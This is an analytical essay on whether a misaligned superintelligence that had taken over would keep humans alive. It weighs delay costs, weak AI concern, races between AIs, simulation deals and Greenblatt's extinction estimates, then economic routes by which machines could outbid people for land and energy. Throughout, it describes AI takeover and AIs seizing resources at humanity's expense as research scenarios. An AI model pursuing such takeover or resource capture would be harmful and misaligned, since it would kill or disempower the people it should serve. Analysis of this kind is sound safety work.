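The luxury goods magnate Bernard Arnault has a fortune of $170 billion, and the same share of it is about $77. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault could easily afford to send you that much but won't.

This is the least that the AI could give up. The hole has to follow the Earth around the Sun, so each collector would need to turn edge-on as it passed between the two. A fixed gap along the Earth's whole orbit would be simpler, but this band, 2*R* wide and 2π*d* long, would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is nearly 100,000 times as much and would cost Arnault about $7 million. Both figures treat the Sun as a point, although it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. If the collectors were as close to the Sun as Mercury is, a band that let all of the Earth's sunlight through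 would cover about 0.7% of the sphere. That would cost Arnault more than a billion dollars, unless other collectors farther out caught the light that missed the Earth. How much energy the AI gives up therefore depends a great deal on the design, but all of these designs leave it with more than 99% of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky says the comparison proves only that being rich doesn't give anyone a reason to spend money on something they don't want. If Arnault gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

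The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence). Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. One suggested a fairer comparison, in which you founded a company that earned $77 a year, Arnault took it over and made it hugely profitable, and you ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. Another pointed out that Arnault can't give $77 to everyone, since that would take over $600 billion, whereas the AI would have to spare only one Earth. A third answered that humans would hardly be the only ones asking, because every earlier generation of AI might want a planet too. All these replies accept Yudkowsky's narrow point, since they are about whether Arnault, or the AI, would want to give.

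He then draws a more doubtful conclusion, asking in the MIRI essay why the solar system would need to be large if an AI did care about humanity. It wouldn't need to be for an AI that cared a great deal. But an AI that cares only slightly will spare people only if doing so takes a small share of its resources, and that share is small because the universe is so large.

### The cost of waiting

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, made this argument in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's industrial growth by something "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood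 Research, similarly estimated that keeping people alive would delay the AI by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

A month matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because the universe is expanding faster and faster. Every year, some galaxies pass out of reach of anything that leaves here, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we can still affect everything within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by one light year per year. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the share of the volume lost each year is three times the share of the radius:

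3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. The table extends his estimate to other delays, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 1 in 900 billion | 1.6 billion |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 25 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 300 billion |
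| Five years | 1 in 1 billion | 1.5 trillion |

Christiano's range corresponds to a delay of between two days and five years. The shares hardly change if spacecraft are slower than light. At a tenth of the speed of light, an AI could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, but it would lose about the same proportion of them by waiting. Ord warns that the standard cosmological model could be wrong, and if the universe's expansion weren't accelerating, galaxies would not move out of reach in this way. Waiting also wastes starlight at a similar rate. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a month is one part in 120 billion of its life.

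Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt shows how he arrived at a month, and it could easily be too short. Suppose an AI stopped expanding on Earth before its waste heat became dangerous, when it had an eighth as much industry in space as on Earth. Its industry in space would have to double three times to match what it had on Earth. If each doubling took a year, the delay would be three years, and the AI would lose about 0.6 billionths of the reachable galaxies. Even with a thirty-year delay, it would lose only six billionths.

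For such an AI, Yudkowsky's comparison leaves out nearly everything it would give up by sparing humans. A month's delay would lose it 25 billion stars, compared with one star if it gave humanity the whole Sun permanently. Even growing everyone's food under lamps would take only a tenth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

An AI might also wait for its own reasons. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion, or raises the chance of success by that much. An AI could move people into shelters while it spent the year testing its probes, so sparing them might add no further delay.

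### How much concern is enough

If humans have nothing to offer the AI and pose no threat to it, it will spare them when *w* > *c*, that is, when their survival is worth more to it than whatever it gives up. Let *V* be the value to the AI of everything it could eventually reach, and *f* the share it loses by sparing humans. If twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much to it, then *c* = *fV*, and the condition becomes

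*w* / *V* > *f*

For a month's delay, *f* is one in 60 billion. Christiano considers this a very low bar. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on goals most of them barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in.

But most of that money comes from a few people who care a great deal. A man who spends his weekends on the grammar of an invented elvish language cares about it far more than most people do. Christiano's examples show that a large and varied population will usually include someone who cares about almost any given thing. A civilization of many different AIs might have that variety too, but a single AI with one goal would not.

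The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because *V* is so large. A month's delay puts 25 billion stars out of reach, or about three for each person alive. To accept the delay, the AI must value keeping a person alive more than everything it could do with three stars over the stars' whole lifetimes. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI whose goals count killing a person as −1 and using a star for its own purposes as +1,000. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to keep humanity alive, since eight billion lives are worth more to it than the solar system. By Ord's figures, though, it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes, because it values eight billion lives as much as eight million stars, and about 9,500 stars become unreachable every second.

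The right way to look at an AI's concern for humans depends on how its goals value additional resources. Ord (2020) writes in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. That would be true for an AI that valued every doubling of its resources equally. By waiting a month, it would lose about one forty-billionth of the value of a doubling, however many galaxies there were. Relative loss also matters to people who give a fixed percentage of their income to charity, even after they get rich. An AI whose goals add up what happens in every part of the universe would compare the value of people with the value of stars, and would usually choose the stars.

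An AI could prefer that humans survive, but too weakly to act on it. One commenter under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* notes that an AI might prefer a world with one more happy person in it, all else being equal, and never act on this because all else is never equal. The same commenter imagines an AI that would pay a dollar to keep you alive. A dollar buys bread today, but it would not be nearly enough in an economy that was taking the Earth apart, where air and food would be expensive manufactured goods.

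### Impatience, races and neglect

Greenblatt lists several reasons, including impatience, why a concern that looked strong enough might still fail to save people. If an AI values each year 1% less than the year before, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of everything it hopes to gain. This is 50 million times one part in 60 billion, so being willing to give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans would no longer be enough. Greenblatt adds that a very impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover, which might not benefit it for years, and more reason to accept an offer from humans.

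Impatience can also make an AI more willing to spare humans, if it values each human life at a fixed amount. An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year places little value on distant galaxies. If it spread out at nearly the speed of light, everything it could reach would be worth only about as much to it as 100,000 stars available today, and it would lose the equivalent of about 80 of those stars by waiting a month. The AI that values eight billion people as highly as eight million stars would readily accept that loss, although a perfectly patient AI with the same values would wait only 14 minutes.

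Competition between AIs is a more serious problem. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If two AIs have industries that double every year, and one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry ends up 6% smaller than its rival's. If the industries double every month, it ends up half the size. In a war between near equals, either gap might decide who gets everything. Both AIs would do better if they agreed to wait, since each would then lose only one part in 60 billion, but each would need a way to check that the other was waiting. Soares does not expect such long struggles. He thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive lead quickly and could then safely wait.

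An AI might also never get around to saving people. Human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their other work. If a company's directors would all be happy to spend $100 a year on protecting newts, the company will probably still do nothing, because discussing it for five minutes would use up more than $100 of their time. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely in an AI. An AI that was already planning the industrial use of a whole planet would have to decide what to do about the people on it.

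### Concern for something other than living people

An AI could keep people alive without preserving the Earth. According to Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and keeping people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take even less. Scanning people's brains and keeping only the digital copies, known as uploads, might take about a trillionth. By Ord's figures, a trillionth is equivalent to a delay of less than two days. An AI with very weak concern for humans would therefore have a reason to choose whichever option satisfied that concern with the fewest resources. Whether uploading counts as death is partly a matter of definition. Greenblatt counts it as death unless the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection, and many people would probably take a stricter view.

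Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that caring about us in the right way is "a narrow target". Suppose an AI spends a billionth of the universe on ensuring that free people get what they want. It might grant every wish, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for the end of the world. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for worms. Its other preferences would also distort its concern for humans. People who want to protect nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise change it. Soares similarly told Christiano that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might build an improved imitation of them, which he would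 not count as sparing us.

This is a good argument against expecting a pleasant future, but a weaker argument that people would die, because in several of these examples they would still have food, air and warmth, even if they hated the way they lived. A reluctance to destroy what already exists may also be a simpler form of concern that is easier to get right. A commenter under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* observes that humans, unlike most things an AI could create, already exist, so the AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them. An AI with this reluctance wouldn't have to work out what people want. It would only have to keep away from them and leave them enough sunlight and a bearable climate.

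### Whether an AI would care at all

Soares doubts that an AI would care even slightly about humans. He thinks that making it care a little, in a way that lasts when it becomes extremely capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. After cars replaced horses, most horses disappeared, and the rest remain because some people enjoy having them around. By his reasoning, an AI might also enjoy having humans around, but it would have to enjoy this more than anything else it could build out of the same material. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people tend to care a little about almost any idea they come across. They suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure, and that AIs would not share it.

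Christiano thinks Soares is far too confident about how an AI's mind would work. He expects most minds to have messy preferences, and sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it. He also knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would robustly not care. Developers train today's systems on human writing and reward them for treating people considerately, so it would be strange for them to learn complete indifference. However, Soares's claim is about how much of that consideration would remain after an AI had changed a great deal, which nobody has observed. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid very high or very low probabilities, which favours Christiano's position over Soares's.

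Messy preferences could also be bad for us. Christiano notes that when sparing people takes almost no resources, even a tiny preference can decide whether an AI does it, and that preference could be for their death. An AI might slightly dislike humans, or might want this particular planet for a giant data centre. A commenter under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asks why an AI that picked up a trillionth of human kindness would not also pick up a trillionth of human cruelty. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people, partly because an AI that thought over its goals would probably not endorse anything so specific.

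Even an AI that cared nothing for humans might spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces one version of this idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on a mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it as "anthropic capture". Suppose a civilization that kept control of its AI runs simulations in which other AIs believe they have just taken over the world, and rewards those that spare the simulated people. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation then has a reason to spare people. If the reward is worth a billionth of the universe and sparing people uses one part in 60 billion, the AI can expect to gain by sparing them if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above about 2%. The AI might also keep humans alive to sell to aliens it meets later. Soares finds it plausible that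 an AI would sell aliens recordings of human brains, but it could store those for billions of years after the people had died. The reader who proposed the example with 1,000 points per star adds that the aliens would have to want these humans in particular, and not be just as happy with a trillion other contented beings. Such bargains depend on so many guesses about who else exists and what they want that they give only weak reason to hope.

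### Estimates of how many would die

In notes for Redwood Research that he describes as "pretty low-effort", Greenblatt makes rough estimates based on these considerations, assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, counting both their own concern and what others might offer them in return, and the chance that impatience, races or neglect would keep them from acting on a small motive at about 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the industrial expansion. He raises this slightly because the AIs might care much more than the minimum or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

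People could also die in the takeover itself, or because the AIs wanted them dead. With these causes included, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50%. He later became somewhat less optimistic, and estimated perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity and perhaps a 25% chance that it causes something close to extinction.

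The result depends mostly on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least slightly. The reader with the example about stars put that chance at no more than 10–15%, and assigned most of it to deals with aliens. With 12.5% in place of 85%, the chance that people have enough protection falls from about 70% to 10%, and industrial expansion would probably kill most of humanity. Greenblatt's method also treats industry and fighting as separate causes of death, although people who saw the seas heating up would fight back, and the AIs might then kill them to remove a threat. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that survival is possible but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare their warning to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant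 doctor might just manage to save the friend.

Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same now whether a takeover would kill 25% of them or 90%, since the survivors would lose control of their future either way. Commenting on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman objected to telling the public that they will almost certainly die, because he thought the real chance was much lower. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, so the claim would mislead them about what matters most to them. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone. In response, Soares added a note at the top of the essay to clarify that it assumed an indifferent AI.

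## Trade, wages and the price of land and energy

An AI that didn't care about humans might still keep them alive because it gained something by dealing with them. This gain is *b* in premise 5. Hall and Waser expected AIs to behave ethically to get such gains, since cooperation, like energy, helps with almost any goal.

Self-interest gives an AI a reason to treat people well only while they have something to offer. Similarly, a café has less reason to charge fair prices if its customers are cruise passengers who will never come back than if they are regulars. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall instead places his hope in moral progress. He argues that people have become better as they became smarter, so machines without our animal heritage could become better still. If so, AIs would care about us and we wouldn't need to pay them. The argument from trade is more ambitious because it is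 meant to work even for an indifferent AI.

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that humans would benefit from trading with ants if we could, though people often cite ants as a reason to doubt that powerful AI would trade with us. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. She guesses that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear out pipes, or leave our kitchens in return for a plate of honey in the garden. We can't arrange any of this because we can't tell ants what we want, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI, however, could explain its terms to us, and we could keep to them.

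Grace shows that a huge difference in power doesn't rule out trade. But her ants can do things that humans can't do cheaply, and she concedes that AI systems will probably do everything humans do at some point. We would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way, though that offer is worth only as much as the trouble of removing the creature by force. Her ants are also cheap to hire because sugar is cheap. If sugar cost a thousand times as much, hiring the colony would cost $5,000 a day, and it would be cheaper for the cafeteria to buy a mop.

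### Hot dogs and buns

Economists answer the worry that AIs would be better at everything with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, who thinks people expect far too much of the principle, illustrates it in his essay for MIRI with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. In Freedonia, ten hot dogs take 6 hours of work and fifteen buns take 4 hours. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours.

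| | Work without trade | Work with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 30 hot dogs and 30 buns: 26 hours | 15 hot dogs and 60 buns: 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 30 hot dogs and 30 buns: 50 hours | 45 hot dogs and no buns: 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia sends 30 buns to Sylvania and gets 15 hot dogs back, so both countries get the lunch they wanted with less work. In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Both therefore gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and here the price is two.

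Suppose Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at making both. The price can stay the same, and Sylvania still saves its five hours. But Freedonia can now make its whole lunch in 94 seconds, and trading saves it less than four seconds. If unloading the truck takes longer than that, Freedonia will stop trading, and Sylvania will go back to working 50 hours.

Sylvania is never worse off than it was on its own, but only because hot dogs in this example require nothing except labour. Real hot dogs also require pigs, which eat grain grown on land. If Freedonia's rich citizens buy Sylvania's fields, Sylvania can't go back to feeding itself. Freedonia could also seize the fields. Trading saves it only one hour out of 26, so it would do better by taking the land if that saved more than an hour after subtracting the hours lost to the war. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model has the same implication.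 Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the land was often worth more to the settlers than anything its owners could have produced for them.

### A wage that buys enough oats

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025), Matthew Barnett points out that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. Even with such technology, a person willing to work for almost nothing could always find a job, but the wage might not pay for food.

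This happened to horses in the United States. Around 1915, the country had about 26 million horses and mules and used roughly a quarter of its cropland to feed them. By 1960, about 3 million were left. Horses were as strong as before, and they must still have had a comparative advantage in something, since that depends only on relative costs. But most of their work was now worth less than their feed, so owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter. Farmers then used the land to feed people and cattle.

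Horses owned no land or shares and couldn't vote, so they depended on what their work was worth to somebody else. People who own nothing but their ability to work would be in a similar position in a fully automated economy, except that they can vote, organize and revolt. The comparison is much weaker for people with property.

### What a field can support

The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Suppose it takes that much to feed one person, and that solar panels on the same plot would supply 40 watts per square metre, as in Freitas's estimate for all the world's land. The plot would yield 80 kilowatts. If a machine worker uses one kilowatt and produces as much as a human worker, the plot can support either one human or 80 machines. Someone who wants it for machines could therefore offer up to 80 times as much rent as a person paying from one human's wages.

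This leaves out the cost of the machines. If building and maintaining the workers and panels took 90% of what they produced, their owner could still offer eight times as much as the human. But a machine that runs around the clock works about four times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week, so assuming that both produce the same amount may understate the machine's output relative to the human's.

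Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, describes this kind of competition as a "Malthusian race". (AIAs are artificially intelligent agents.) Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth keeps people close to the minimum they can live on. Korinek treats humans and machines alike, as two populations that work, consume resources and multiply. The race comes down to one comparison. A worker who produces *a* and needs *c* square metres of land can pay a rent of at most *a*/*c* per square metre. As long as machine workers can pay more than the current rent, it is profitable to build more of them, which drives the rent up to what they can just afford. Humans can then live on their wages only if

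*a*(human) / *c*(human) ≥ *a*(machine) / *c*(machine)

A similar rule determines which of two species survives on a single resource. Engineers can keep reducing the land and energy a machine needs, but the human body changes very slowly.

Humans would probably gain at first, because machines would mainly need things that people hardly use, such as silicon, and would make many goods cheaper. Conflict would begin once there were enough machines to push up the price of land and energy. Even then, people might not starve, but the population could still shrink because couples couldn't afford a home with room for children.

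How far machines can outbid people also depends on how people get their food. The table still uses the assumption of one kilowatt per machine worker and excludes the cost of equipment. The last row adds the assumption that microbes could turn 10% of the electricity used into food energy.

| Source of one person's food | Electricity given up | Machine workers it could run |
|---|---|---|
| A field that could hold very good solar panels | 80 kilowatts | 80 |
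| The same field, with the yield of today's solar farms | 20 kilowatts | 20 |
| Indoor crops under lamps, at 2% efficiency | 5 kilowatts | 5 |
| Food from microbes, at 10% efficiency | 1 kilowatt | 1 |

If land became extremely expensive, people would have a strong reason to switch from food grown in fields to food from microbes. Someone as productive as a machine worker could then just about pay for the energy in their meals, though not for a home. Better food technology could therefore protect people much more than comparative advantage does, but it would not protect anyone whose work was worth a hundredth of a machine's.

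### Wages in bread and wages in land

Barnett derives his forecast from a standard economic formula. With exponents chosen for illustration, it is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1

*Y* is total output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of workers, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. If machines can do every job, they count as workers too. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which here is 0.6 × *Y*/*L*. The rent for a unit of land is 0.1 × *Y*/*W*. The table shows what happens if the number of workers increases a thousandfold while land stays the same.

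| What else changes | Wage | Rent of a plot | Land that one wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Falls by 94% | 63 times as high | A thousandth as much |
| Capital also grows a thousandfold | Falls by half | 500 times as high | A thousandth as much |
| Capital grows a thousandfold and technology becomes ten times better | 5 times as high | 5,000 times as high | A thousandth as much |

Barnett expects an outcome like the first row if software workers multiply faster than railways and factories. He also thinks AI might improve technology quickly enough to keep wages high for many years, as in the last row. But technology and capital don't change the last column, because both raise wages and rents by the same factor. A worker in the last row can buy five times as many goods on average but only a thousandth as much land. That worker could have excellent medicine and entertainment and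 still be unable to afford a vegetable garden. People would be safe only if better technology also reduced the land and energy needed to keep them alive.

Collapsing wages needn't stop people from affording things made mostly with labour, because those things get cheaper too. If robots are so common that a taxi driver earns pennies, taxi rides also cost pennies. The same is much less true of things that need a lot of land or energy, because machines compete for land and energy and push up their prices. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer for the same reason, since even cheap resources have prices.

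Barnett expects wages to fall in the long run because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding workers to the same land lowers wages. If all workers were human, starvation would eventually make them scarce and push wages back up, but machines would replace the missing workers. The argument is sound, but it gives little indication of when wages would fall. Even if productivity doubled every year, it would take 430 years to grow by that factor, although the true limit could be much lower. Barnett's estimates of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, therefore depend mostly on his judgment about how soon progress will slow or capital will run short.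 He isn't predicting starvation, because people can live on dividends, welfare and charity.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and the amount of computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy. Because the number of humans is fixed, the economy can keep growing only if computers also do every bottleneck job, even those that comparative advantage might suggest leaving to humans. People would still earn wages because their work saves computing power, but a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. For example, if replacing an accountant takes computing power worth $50 a day, the accountant can earn at most $50 a day.

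Restrepo proves that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. If 1% of the workforce, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what 1% of the workforce produced before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose whatever they had been producing outside the zone. A competitive economy already uses its workers efficiently, so the move can't increase total output. The workers must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone as they could inside it.

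The zone would still need land, though, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if output depends on other finite resources like this, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The hot dog example broke down for the same reason. He expects the problem to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents together would still rise, and humans own the land as well as their labour. This protects humanity as a whole, but the higher rents would go to landlords, not to tenants whose wages fall.

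In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income eventually falls to zero. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which point the contribution of eight billion brains would be negligible. Wages might still be higher than today's, but workers would have to bid for land against owners of capital who receive almost all the world's income.

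### Losing land without a theft

An AI that obeyed every property law could still take the resources humans need. It could sell engineering and legal advice for less than any human firm, then use the profits to buy farms. A farmer who is offered ten times what the land earns will probably sell. The people who used to eat the wheat have no say in the sale, and the law doesn't treat a higher price for bread as an injury to them. This could happen even if no AI had a drive to acquire resources and every system did exactly what its owner asked, since human investors might also prefer to use the land for solar panels instead of wheat.

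Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, describes how trade between automated companies could end in human extinction without any single person or machine being responsible. Companies adopt software that does managers' work, because companies without it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and electricity begin to trade mainly with one another, until they no longer need supplies from anyone else. Critch calls this network a "production web". It sells people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court, and countries that regulate it strictly lose business to those that don't. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need but machines don't, run out.

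Critch tells the story in three versions, with different jobs automated first and banks responding differently, to show that the outcome doesn't depend on such details. In all three, any company that holds back loses out to its competitors. But a company that competes hard can still pay its profits to human shareholders, who need food and, if they remain in control, could accept slightly lower profits to keep the farms. The story therefore requires that owners lose control or no longer know what their companies are doing, which Critch does assume. In his story, the companies' real objectives come from training and are opaque, and their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The story is therefore partly about misaligned AI, even though no single system plans a takeover.

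*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies serve people largely because they need people's labour and spending. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. The paper draws on Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who distinguish machines that take over narrow tasks from technology that replaces workers altogether. If AI replaces workers, money stops flowing to the people whose spending guides what companies produce.

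Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that humans rely on, because a few poor customers wouldn't bring in enough money to sustain them. At the same time, virtual worlds could be almost free. In the table of wages and rents above, the milder outcome can turn into the harsher one just because the number of machine workers keeps growing while the amount of land does not.

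*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness, because the process would take years, and voters angry about rising food prices could interrupt it long before food ran out. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That would slow a political response, but rich industries regularly lose political fights when most voters are suffering.

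In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimated a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out, and a further 50% chance that it dies out later because people gradually hand the economy over to machines. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept this willingly and gain power by doing so. His evidence is that a surprising number of the hundreds of AI developers he has talked to seemed comfortable with human extinction. That is worrying, but such conversations are a poor basis for predicting what the whole world will do, and he doesn't show how he arrived at 50%. He proposes protecting industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses keep a financial interest in human survival.

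### Landowners, taxpayers and voters

The strongest economic reply is that humans already own the land, the power stations and the companies that build AI. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate work, predict that wages will collapse but most people will become vastly better off because they also earn income from investments. A person who owns the field that feeds them can't be priced out of it. If its rent rises a thousandfold, they can keep growing wheat, or rent the field out and buy food elsewhere.

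Ownership is very unequal, however. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth. Suppose that wages disappear, all income goes to owners in proportion to their wealth, and rents remain a tenth of total income. Cropland for half of humanity is about 6% of all land outside Antarctica. If all land costs the same per hectare, renting that cropland would take 0.6% of the world's income, or about a third of what the poorest half would receive. On average, they could afford to eat, however high rents rose in absolute terms. But many people own nothing or are in debt, and they would have no income.

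A tax could cover them. On the same assumptions, renting all the cropland that feeds humanity would take 12% of the world's land rents, or 1.2% of its total income. If that cropland were three times as expensive as other land, it would take about 2.9% of total income. The revenue would rise with rents, so machines could not outbid a government that collected this tax. Harvesting and transport would add to the cost, but machines would make them cheap. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing what it earns.

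Feeding everyone would therefore be affordable, but governments would have to choose to do it. Korinek notes that present tax systems are designed for people who earn money by working. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have much reason to listen to citizens they no longer needed as workers or soldiers. Oil has had this effect in some countries, such as Equatorial Guinea, where the rulers became rich while much of the population stayed poor. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, saved most of the proceeds in a fund for the whole country. These cases suggest that it matters a great deal whether countries decide how to share the income before they depend on it.

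People might also sell their land too cheaply or too soon. The owners of machines could earn more from a field than any farmer, so they could always make a tempting offer, and some sellers would spend the money within a few years. One safeguard would be to forbid people to sell a basic share of their land and to give them a permanent right to a certain amount of energy each year. These protections would reserve some resources for humans, but they would have to survive lobbying by everyone who could profit from ending them.

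All these safeguards require AI systems, or the people who direct them, to respect property and pay taxes. An AI that could ignore the courts would comply only if it had a reason other than legal enforcement.

### Data centres and household bills

Machines already compete with people for electricity, though on a small scale. According to the International Energy Agency, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts, which is less than 2% of the world's electricity and about 7% of the energy that human bodies use. Solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre would need 5,500 square kilometres to supply that much power, or about 0.01% of the world's farmland. If data centres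 kept doubling their consumption every five years, they would not use as much energy as humanity uses for everything today until the 2060s.

The agency attributes about three quarters of the projected increase to AI. It expects equipment shortages and delays in connecting data centres to the grid to limit growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned data centres that would need far more power than local grids can supply, and some of those projects will never be built. These bottlenecks give governments time to respond, but they can raise prices for everyone on a crowded grid.

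The clearest effect on household bills so far is in the eastern United States, where PJM runs a grid that serves 67 million people. PJM holds auctions in which power companies promise to have enough capacity available when demand peaks. The price was $29 per megawatt per day in the year to May 2025, $270 in the following year and $329, the highest price allowed, from June 2026. For a household that needs 2 kilowatts at the peak, that is about $2 a month, then $16, then $20. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that without existing and expected data centres, the auctions would have cost about 63% less in the year to May 2026 and 45% less in the year after, a difference of roughly $10 and $9 a month for that household.

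Data centres don't always raise electricity prices. The average American household paid about 5% more per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2024, but utilities were also replacing old power lines, repairing storm damage and paying more for gas. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Prices rise when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations, as has happened on PJM's grid.

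When supplies are short, data centres can easily outbid households for electricity. An AI chip that rents for two dollars an hour uses only about 12 cents' worth of electricity per hour at household prices. If electricity became ten times as expensive, the chip's owner could still pay the bill and have 80 cents an hour left for the chip and the building. Most families could not pay ten times as much. Governments can limit the damage by changing who pays. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved rules for one large utility that make big new data centres pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less.

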